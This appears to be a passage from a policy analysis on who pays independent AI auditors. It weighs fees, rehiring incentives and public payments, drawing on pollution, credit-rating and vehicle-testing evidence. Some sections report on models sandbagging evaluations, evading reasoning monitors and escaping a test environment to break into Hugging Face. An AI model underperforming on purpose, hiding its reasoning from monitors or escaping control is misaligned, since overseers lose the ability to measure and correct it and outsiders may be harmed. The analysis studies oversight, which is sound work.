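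Auditors may also choose to do more testing as it gets cheaper. OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of AI as it has improved. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use, measured at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. If auditors do the same, a rising annual bill could partly reflect better audits.

### When more money doesn't buy detection

All these calculations assume that the behaviour sometimes appears during a test and that the auditor recognises it. If a model never shows the behaviour during tests, paying for more runs will not reveal it.

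Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is a clear example of the problem. A model might do badly on a hacking test but then use that ability after release. An auditor who sees a low score has to work out whether the model couldn't do the task or deliberately underperformed.

In December 2025, AISI announced a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025). The full paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. The blue team acted as the auditor and had to identify these models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

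To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The blue team couldn't reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from honest ones. The most promising approach was to give a model a little extra training and see whether it improved. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models to their full performance. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

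This was a small contest with artificially trained models, so it can't give a detection rate for real ones. It does suggest that an auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is can sometimes train the model first and then measure it, without deciding whether the original score was genuine. Even if a government paid for the extra training, the auditor would need the developer's permission to train the model, which goes well beyond the access most evaluators get.

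Another option is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, as METR did with GPT-5. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading. Reading the reasoning is fairly cheap while it is informative, but that may not last. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

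Researchers disagree about how bad the situation already is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more hopeful, telling NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Both could be right, since Selsam was describing a trend and Mallen was describing today's models.

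Where no reliable method exists, paying for research doesn't guarantee finding one. Suppose a research programme costs $5 million a year and has a 20% chance each year of producing a method that works. On average, success would take five years and cost $25 million, and the chance of still having no working method after five years would be about one in three. Bova et al.'s model leaves out this uncertainty, although a real auditor might pay for staff, computing and research and still be unable to detect the behaviour.

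## Do AI companies reward strict auditors or lenient ones?

An auditor's profit depends on both what clients will pay and what the work costs. In the earlier example, a careful auditor with 20 audits a year would need an extra $750,000 per audit to earn as much as a careless rival. The largest AI companies could easily afford that. If they paid it, the profit gap would close, and Bova et al. would lose their main argument for public payment. If they prefer lenient auditors, the profit gap is wider than the difference in costs.

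Bova et al. expect companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably, but concede that some companies may value the prestige of a strict one. Data on fees would help settle this, but companies and auditors rarely publish any. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) make even the contract's terms confidential. The best evidence comes from older industries, where researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was true.

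### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a randomised trial in which they worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

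The trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so the auditors had little to gain by pleasing the factories. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements at randomly chosen factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

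Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

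The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose once the regulator had accurate figures.

This is unusually strong evidence that having the auditee pay can corrupt an audit, because random assignment rules out the possibility that dirtier factories ended up with worse auditors. It is weaker evidence about central payment alone, since the researchers changed several things together and the back-checks may account for much of the effect.

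The trial also tested the honesty of Gujarat's auditors more than their skill, because any competent engineer can measure soot in a chimney. An AI auditor with no financial tie to the developer could still miss deceptive behaviour because nobody has invented a good test for it, and a second team checking the result might miss it too. So the trial supports Bova et al.'s view that clients reward leniency, but it doesn't show that paying auditors independently would lead them to invest in new detection methods.

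### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the safest grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency seemed reluctant to award AAA, the bank could switch to a more compliant one, as Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

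Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors in slices of differing risk. They found that one of the top credit rating agencies often made adjustments outside its main model that enlarged the AAA slice. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated securities met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down.

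The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A housing crash would have led to downgrades even if the agencies had been strict, so the figure is weaker evidence of lenient ratings than it looks.

A change in how Standard & Poor's charged for bond ratings in the 1970s gives cleaner evidence on whether ratings depend on who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two main agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. At first, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, mainly for weaker bonds and for those likely to bring in larger fees.

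AI developers also choose among a small number of evaluators, so they could shop around in the same way. They have less reason to for now, because they can sell their models without any certificate, while banks often needed a high rating to sell a security to cautious investors. Their incentives will become more like the banks' if governments start to reward passing an audit with benefits such as protection from lawsuits.

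### Competition among vehicle testers

More competition between auditors doesn't necessarily make them stricter. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles failed, since those customers could easily go elsewhere. The state limited what testers could charge, and new facilities seem to have used leniency to attract business instead.

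In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) measured a similar effect in California. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their vehicle than to one that had failed it.

Clients can therefore reward leniency without paying a higher fee. If a client returns after each audit with probability *a*, an auditor can expect this many audits from the relationship:

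1 ÷ (1 − a)

As an invented example, suppose a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of being rehired after each audit and a strict one has a 70% chance. On average, the lenient auditor will do 10 audits and the strict one about 3.3. At a profit of $200,000 per audit, the lenient auditor earns $2 million in total and the strict one about $667,000. The strict auditor would have to make $600,000 per audit to catch up. An auditor with many possible clients could replace a lost one, but an auditor of frontier AI has only a handful.

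The New York result casts some doubt on Bova et al.'s hope that many auditors with overlapping duties would make collusion harder. Extra auditors help if someone other than the companies assigns the work, but companies that choose their own auditors also have more chances to find a lenient one.

A driver whose car fails an emissions test gets a repair bill, while most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people. But an AI company has some reason to want an accurate audit, because it can lose customers, face lawsuits or have its own systems damaged if its model misbehaves.

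### Why strictness might pay

An auditor's main asset is that people believe its reports. Scholl notes that Arthur Andersen lost its customers after fraud came to light at Enron, an energy company it audited. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) describes a milder case in Germany. After ComROAD, a company audited by KPMG, turned out to have faked most of its sales, the share prices of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3%, and more clients than usual left KPMG that year. German law gave auditors a lot of protection from shareholders' lawsuits, so the fall in share prices probably reflected lost trust more than expected legal costs.

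A mistake can hurt an auditor's reputation only after somebody discovers it, and people are more likely to discover fake sales than a model's hidden ability. Penalties can also be small. Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Some direct evidence that clients pay more for rigorous auditors comes from Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the researchers who ran the trial there, found that a few auditors did good work even under the old system. These auditors appeared to earn higher fees, although the estimate is imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The researchers suggest that hiring a trusted auditor protected a factory from closer scrutiny. If so, factories paid extra for rigour because the regulator could punish them and had some idea of which auditors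 to believe. Few AI regulators have both that power and that knowledge yet.

Business customers that depend on a model, such as banks or hospitals, might also insist on a credible audit before buying, just as the buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code. Scholl doubts that all AI buyers would do this. Some might take light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, particularly since people other than the buyer would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe.

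An AI company preparing to sell shares has reasons to want an auditor that is respected but discloses little. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. Investors buying those shares would want to know about hidden safety problems, which can be expensive. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a thorough published audit could also reveal trade secrets before a listing or give evidence to future plaintiffs.

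The prestige argument is strongest when a company has lost the public's trust. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write a report on the incident. An evaluator known for leniency would have been of little use, because few people would have believed its report.

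Companies can also want auditors to be strict in private. An evaluator that finds a hole in a monitoring system saves the developer from discovering it during an attack. Goodfire, an AI company that studies the internal workings of models, now does this kind of work for OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. A company could pay well for such findings and still not want them made public. Bova et al. use a single figure for an auditor's profit, which doesn't separate private findings from public ones, but a government needs an auditor that will also report problems to outsiders.

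### The White House accord and Anthropic's three tiers

The Hugging Face attack and other incidents led AI companies to make promises about outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Its signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

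The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC reported that the companies' pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and how they would report. A company could keep its promise by hiring the most lenient evaluator it could find, so signing shows that it wants to be seen to accept scrutiny, but not that it would pay for a strict evaluation.

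Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of the talks.

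A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing the redacted text.

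METR is at the top of a planned three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

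It makes sense to start new evaluators at the bottom, since they have to learn how the company's systems work and show that they can protect its secrets. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, so an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be careful about what it writes in its first report, even if Anthropic never intends to punish criticism.

METR's terms are still evidence for the prestige argument. Anthropic gave up its veto for METR, whose approval probably carries the most weight with outsiders, but kept control over less established evaluators. Its reputation for rigour seems to have got METR better terms, but not money.

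### OpenAI's contracts with assessors

Earlier agreements required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before releasing research based on their work, according to published contract excerpts. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

On November 16, OpenAI signed new agreements with four assessors. The terms differ considerably, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

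| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Covers one run; narrower than METR had proposed |
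| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

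These terms are better than a general right of approval, but they fall short of what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the question on which a strict auditor may be least welcome.

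### What the companies pay

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for a favourable verdict, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a different assessor next time.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Clients rarely argue that someone else should pay their auditor, which suggests that Anthropic takes the conflict of interest seriously.

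METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, but it earns no fees for its rigour because it refuses developers' money. It also took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. Bova et al. concede that prestige could close the profit gap, but this would require a company's respect for a strict auditor to turn into income. For METR, that respect has led to access and perhaps to donations.

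Funding can also come with a confidentiality requirement. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research group, to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, under an agreement that barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then advertised o3's record score on the test. It had seen many of the problems and solutions beforehand, although it had promised not to train on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence that the score was wrong, but for a while readers could not know that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch later said it should have pushed harder to be open about the funding.

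The companies' worries about secrecy could also reduce auditors' income. One proposal in the autumn negotiations would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a rule applied to whole organisations and not just individual staff, an auditor with fixed costs of $15 million a year would have to recover all of it from a single developer, and would find it very hard to risk offending that developer.

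### Access as a reward

An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company if it needs the company's permission to do its work. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that companies grant access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He thought that this led to short testing periods and limited access. Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

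Access to unreleased models is valuable because it lets an evaluator publish findings nobody else has, which helps it attract donors and researchers. An evaluator that loses access must wait for the public release and test the model through the ordinary interface. The $200,000 in the rehiring example above could also stand for the donations that follow an important report, so a nonprofit that charged nothing would face the same temptation.

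A company can punish an evaluator without expelling it, for example by offering four days for the next assessment instead of ten, or by approving fewer interviews. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Restrictions like these can have innocent explanations, such as security or a tight release schedule, so an outsider would struggle to prove that one was a punishment.

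Employees who talk to evaluators may also feel the pressure. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees stayed silent, auditors would lose a good source of leads.

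METR's record is the best evidence against the idea that AI companies punish strict auditors. Although METR's findings about weak monitoring and possible rogue deployments were unwelcome, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, and OpenAI invited it back for another assessment.

METR may be a special case, though. It is so well known that a company that dropped it after a critical report would make news, and its donors would keep it going. A new evaluator with one client and no reputation has no such donors, and few people would notice if the company didn't invite it back. Small firms like this are therefore likely to be the most tempted to be lenient, and they are the ones that would have to grow if governments wanted many more audits. A public payment could replace the fees such a firm lost by being strict, but the firm would get back inside the company only if the government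 had the power to require access.

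## If detection became cheap, would public payment still be needed?

Cheaper detection would reduce the public payment that careful auditors need. It would remove the need completely only if careful audits became at least as profitable as superficial ones. If AI companies pay more for lenient auditors, careful audits could remain less profitable even when they cost almost nothing extra.

Bova et al. give a third reason why careful auditing might be worthwhile, besides cheap innovation and companies' wish for a prestigious auditor. A company could struggle to win its users' trust if a rival could show that it had a more relevant and reliable audit.

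Careful auditors don't have to lose money for the problem to arise. It is enough that superficial work pays better.

### What happens as the profit gap shrinks

Bova et al. tried several profit gaps while holding the vigilant payment at 1.2. With no gap, careful auditing became the norm. With a gap somewhere between 0 and 1, the same payment reduced unsafe behaviour more than in the main example. With a larger gap, it worked less well, and a gap larger than the payment left auditors with no reason to audit carefully.

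A smaller profit gap helps partly because it gives auditors less reason to become complacent. When companies are always safe, an auditor that gives up gains only the profit gap, so if the gap falls from 1 to 0.4, the gain does too.

The result for a gap of zero is weaker evidence about cheap detection than it looks, because it includes the payment of 1.2, which real auditors don't receive. Bova et al. cite this result to argue that careful auditors would already be common if the gap didn't exist. Without the payment, however, auditors in the model would drift between careful and superficial work, spending about half of their time on each.

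Bova et al.'s equations also show how sharply behaviour changes around zero. When there is no public payment, auditors do careful work for this share of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(49 × β × gap))

Here 49 is one less than the number of auditors, and β measures how strongly auditors respond to differences in earnings. If β is 2.2, an auditor has a 90% chance of copying a peer who earns 1 more. Auditors then work carefully 4% of the time if the gap is 0.03 and 96% of the time if it is −0.03. With the published β of 0.02, auditors would barely respond to these gaps, and would work carefully 49% and 51% of the time. A tiny advantage for careful work would therefore be enough only if auditors responded strongly to differences in earnings.

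### Splitting the gap into costs and fees

Bova et al. treat the gap as a single number, although their reasons for expecting it concern both costs and fees. Splitting it in two, which they don't do, shows how much cheaper detection could achieve. An auditor's profit is its fee minus its costs, so:

profit gap = extra cost of careful work + extra fee for leniency

The extra fee is negative if companies pay more for rigour.

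Suppose careful work costs an auditor 0.7 more than lenient work, and leniency earns 0.3 more. The gap is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, as in the main example, but the split is invented. If the extra cost falls by 90%, the gap becomes 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37. The government can then pay much less, but it still has to pay, because a gap of 0.3 would remain even if careful work cost nothing extra.

If companies pay 0.1 more for a strict auditor, the gap after the same fall in costs is 0.07 − 0.1 = −0.03, and public payment is no longer needed. At the original cost, the gap would be 0.6, so the extra fee closes it only once costs have fallen by about 86%. If companies paid 0.8 more, careful auditing would be more profitable even at the original cost.

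Costs could also rise as tests become obsolete faster. If the extra cost doubled to 1.4 and leniency still earned 0.3, the gap would be 1.7, and a payment of 1.2 would no longer cover it.

Lenient auditors can also earn more by being rehired, and cheaper detection wouldn't change that. In the earlier rehiring example, the strict auditor would need a public payment of $400,000 per audit to match the lenient one's total earnings, even if careful work cost nothing extra and the lenient auditor lost its payment every time.

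Lower costs also narrow the gap only to the extent that careful auditors keep the savings. If their clients bargained fees down by 0.4 while superficial auditors' fees stayed the same, the gap in the first example would fall to 0.77 instead of 0.37. There is a little evidence on this from accounting. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports that offices that adopted AI did noticeably better audits, but their fees didn't change, partly because the technology needed a large initial investment. Clients apparently didn't get the savings, though there may have been few at first.

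The extra fee for a strict audit may depend on what other AI companies do. If no company has a strict audit, none loses customers for lacking one, but once a few have one, the others may have to follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar game in which firms can settle on either good or bad standards until a law rules out the bad ones. If AI auditing works this way, public payment might be needed only until enough companies have switched to strict auditors.

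### Why the payment should fall with the gap

A government that kept paying the same amount after detection became cheap could cause overregulation. For a gap of 1, a payment above about 2.8 makes careful work profitable even among companies that are always unsafe. This threshold falls in proportion to the gap, to 1.03 for a gap of 0.37.

A payment of 1.2 would then exceed the limit, so auditors would slow companies down even where the risks were low enough for society to prefer speed. This helps explain why careful auditing spread outside the dilemma zone when Bova et al. removed the gap.

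If careful auditing paid better than careless auditing even without public money, cutting the government's payment wouldn't change that. Bova et al. suggest that if detection rates prove very high, governments could impose milder restrictions on the companies that auditors catch, unless those companies' systems might badly harm outsiders.

### Superficial auditors get better tools too

Cheap tools would also help auditors that invest nothing in research. Such an auditor could run free testing software and catch some of the unsafe companies it used to miss. It would then lose its vigilant payment less often, so the government would have to pay more to make careful work worthwhile.

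The payment must still exceed the gap divided by 1 − p_l², where p_l is the superficial auditor's detection rate. If the gap is 0.37 and this rate rises from 0 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.37 to 0.37 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.41, a small increase compared with the fall from 1 to 0.37. The unsquared rate makes more sense for an auditor with only one client, and it gives a threshold of 0.37 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.53.

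Bova et al. point out that any given payment stops working once superficial audits become good enough. The highest superficial detection rate at which it still works is:

√(1 − gap ÷ payment)

With a payment of 1.2, this limit is 0.41 for a gap of 1 and 0.83 for a gap of 0.37. A payment of 0.4 would also cover the smaller gap, but its limit would be only 0.27. A government that cut its payment to the minimum would therefore have to raise it again as free tools improved.

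Better superficial audits can also make careful ones less necessary. In the main example, a detection rate of about 0.42 is enough to make companies behave safely. If free software raised every auditor to that rate, superficial audits would deter unsafe behaviour by themselves, and paying for careful ones would add little.

The detection rate a cheap audit needs depends on how much a company gains by skipping precautions. If skipping them made a company three times as fast and carried a 75% risk of disaster, the rate would have to be 0.6 instead of 0.42. Software good enough for one market could therefore be inadequate in another where the race was more intense.

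Auditors could also repeat cheap audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor that inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control it inspects. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8 ÷ 20, or 32%, in one year and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three years. The paper adds that automated checks can raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost per check.

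Repetition works well there because the auditor inspects different controls each time. It helps much less if a test always misses the same kind of problem. Suppose a cheap test can detect only 40% of dangerous behaviours, and detects those 75% of the time. Running it once gives a detection rate of 0.3, and repeating it cannot raise that above 0.4, just short of what the main example requires. A model that recognises the test could create this blind spot. Three years is also a long time to wait when companies release new models every few months.

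### Cheap detection could make quality harder to see

Expensive detection has one advantage for a government. Bova et al. note that it makes serious auditors easier to recognise before they do any audits.

Suppose a government offers 0.5 per audit to any auditor with an experienced research team and plenty of computing power, which together cost 0.7 per audit. A superficial auditor that acquired them only to qualify would lose 0.2 per audit, so it doesn't apply. A careful nonprofit that already has them does apply, and donors cover the rest of its costs. If the cost of the team and computing power then falls to 0.07, the superficial auditor can qualify at a profit of 0.43 per audit and go on writing lenient reports.

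Research on job applications shows what can happen when AI makes a sign of quality easy to produce. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared over 5 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, from before and after the site introduced an AI writing tool. The tool, given to some workers in April 2023, wrote a cover letter for a particular job in one click.

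Workers who had previously written less tailored letters improved the most, so employers could learn less about a worker from the letter. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in overall hiring or pay.

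*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same site to model what happens when written applications no longer take the effort that made them a sign of ability. In the model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than in the market before language models.

Audit reports could lose their value as a signal in the same way. A long, detailed report is some evidence of weeks of expert work if only experts can produce one, but much weaker evidence if an automated auditor can write it in an afternoon. The effect on auditors might be smaller, because experienced staff are harder to fake than a cover letter. But if governments responded as the employers did, they would rely more on reputation, which would benefit METR and make it harder for new auditors to enter a field that needs more of them.

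Cheap detection would also give governments a more direct way to judge the quality of audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. Repeating audits would be cheap too, and a government that repeated them would discover more of what auditors had missed.

Cheaper detection could reduce the necessary payment considerably. In the earlier example, where the government discovered only half of auditors' failures, the payment had to be larger than 2. Suppose cheaper tools reduce the gap to 0.37, raise superficial auditors' detection rate to 0.3 and let the government discover 90% of their failures. The payment would then have to be larger than 0.37 ÷ (0.9 × 0.91), or about 0.45. But if both auditors use tools with the same blind spot, repeating the audit won't reveal the failure.

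### Paying for audits or paying for research

A government can spend some of its money on research into detection methods that every auditor can use, rather than only paying for individual audits. This directly reduces the cost part of the profit gap, and it may be much cheaper because many auditors can share the results.

In the earlier example, five auditors split 100 audits a year and each spends $15 million on its own research, so careful work costs an extra $750,000 per audit. If leniency also earns $100,000 more per audit, the gap in profit between lenient and careful work is $850,000. A government that relies on vigilant payments and discovers every failure then has to pay more than $85 million a year. If it instead funds one $15 million research programme and gives the results to all five auditors, the gap falls to $100,000. It then has to pay about $10 million for the audits, which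 brings the total to about $25 million.

This comparison makes sharing look easier than it is. Auditors still couldn't share secret test questions freely, and each would need skilled people to adapt the methods and interpret the results. The research programme also wouldn't remove the $100,000 an auditor gains by being lenient. If the government funded only the research, auditors would have excellent tools but still have a financial reason not to look thoroughly.

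The UK already funds methods in this way. Its AI Assurance Innovation Fund will spend £11 million on new ways to check AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the government is putting £10.5 million into a centre at the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to develop practical tools for assessing AI risks. The two sums probably overlap, because the centre is a key part of the fund. The full £11 million is only about what the illustrative auditor spends on research in a year.

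Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and AI companies to invest in methods that would make their two highest assurance levels practical and affordable. These include ways to confirm how a company has used its computing power, which could reveal hidden training runs, and devices that signal when a system has changed since its last audit. Independent teams would try to fool these tools before anyone relied on them. Auditors could share the tools more freely than test questions because developers couldn't defeat them simply by training on the answers.

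Public research money may also be most useful for tests that no client needs yet. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* recommends balancing tests close to what current systems can do with tests for more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how long a sudden jump in ability could go unnoticed. An auditor that depends on fees has good reason to build tests for this year's models, but much less reason to build one that every model will pass for the next two years.

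If leniency is the main problem, a government could also change how companies get their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, because AI companies now either evaluate themselves or choose their outside evaluators.

The table uses the invented numbers from above to show how the best use of public money depends on both costs and fees.

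| | Companies pay 0.3 more for leniency | Companies pay 0.1 more for rigour |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful work costs 0.7 more** | Gap of 1. Fund shared research and make vigilant payments for audits. | Gap of 0.6. Fund shared research, and make vigilant payments until the extra cost falls below 0.1. |
| **Careful work costs 0.07 more** | Gap of 0.37. More research would help little. Keep making smaller vigilant payments, or stop companies from choosing their own auditors. | Gap of −0.03. Stop paying for audits, but keep shared methods up to date and check auditors' work. |

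Different kinds of AI may belong in different parts of the table. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* reports that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Some kinds of checking are evidently profitable without vigilant payments, though these figures don't show how careful the work is. A government could leave audits of an ordinary customer-service chatbot to this market and still pay for tests of whether a frontier model hides dangerous behaviour.

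## Could levies, insurers or government testers replace payments to auditors?

Instead of paying private auditors out of taxes, a government that wants careful audits could make AI companies pay into a common fund, require them to buy liability insurance, or test their models with its own staff.

| | Levy or pooled fund | Mandatory insurance | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | AI companies, in proportion to their spending | AI companies, through their premiums | Taxpayers, or AI companies through fees |
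| **Who chooses the auditor** | The fund | The insurer, which the AI company chooses | The agency does the work itself |
| **Who funds new methods** | The fund, if it sets money aside | Insurers, for harms they might have to pay for | The agency |
| **Main weakness** | Superficial auditors still earn more if everyone gets the same fee | The worst disasters are too big to insure | Scarce staff, and delays where the risks are low |

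### A levy or pooled fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier AI companies pay for audits together, through an AI Assessment Fund. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital expenditure at $19 billion to $100 billion, and estimated the contribution at about $10 million to $50 million. They said this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

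Five such companies would raise between $47.5 million and $250 million a year. In the earlier example with 100 audits a year, a government needed about $25 million if it funded shared research, and more than $85 million if it relied on vigilant payments alone. The fund could cover the cheaper plan even if every company paid the minimum.

Capital expenditure is an awkward basis for a levy, though, because it covers lasting assets such as data centres. A developer that rents its computing power may record the rent as a running cost and owe very little, while the cloud company that owns the data centre pays the levy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on oversight of frontier AI, has a definition that would avoid this by counting everything a company spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however its accountants classify the spending. The bill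 uses this definition only to decide which companies it covers.

A levy on AI development spending might need a rate higher than 0.05%. A company just inside the bill's top tier spends $10 billion on AI development over three years, so a 0.05% levy would raise only about $1.7 million a year from it.

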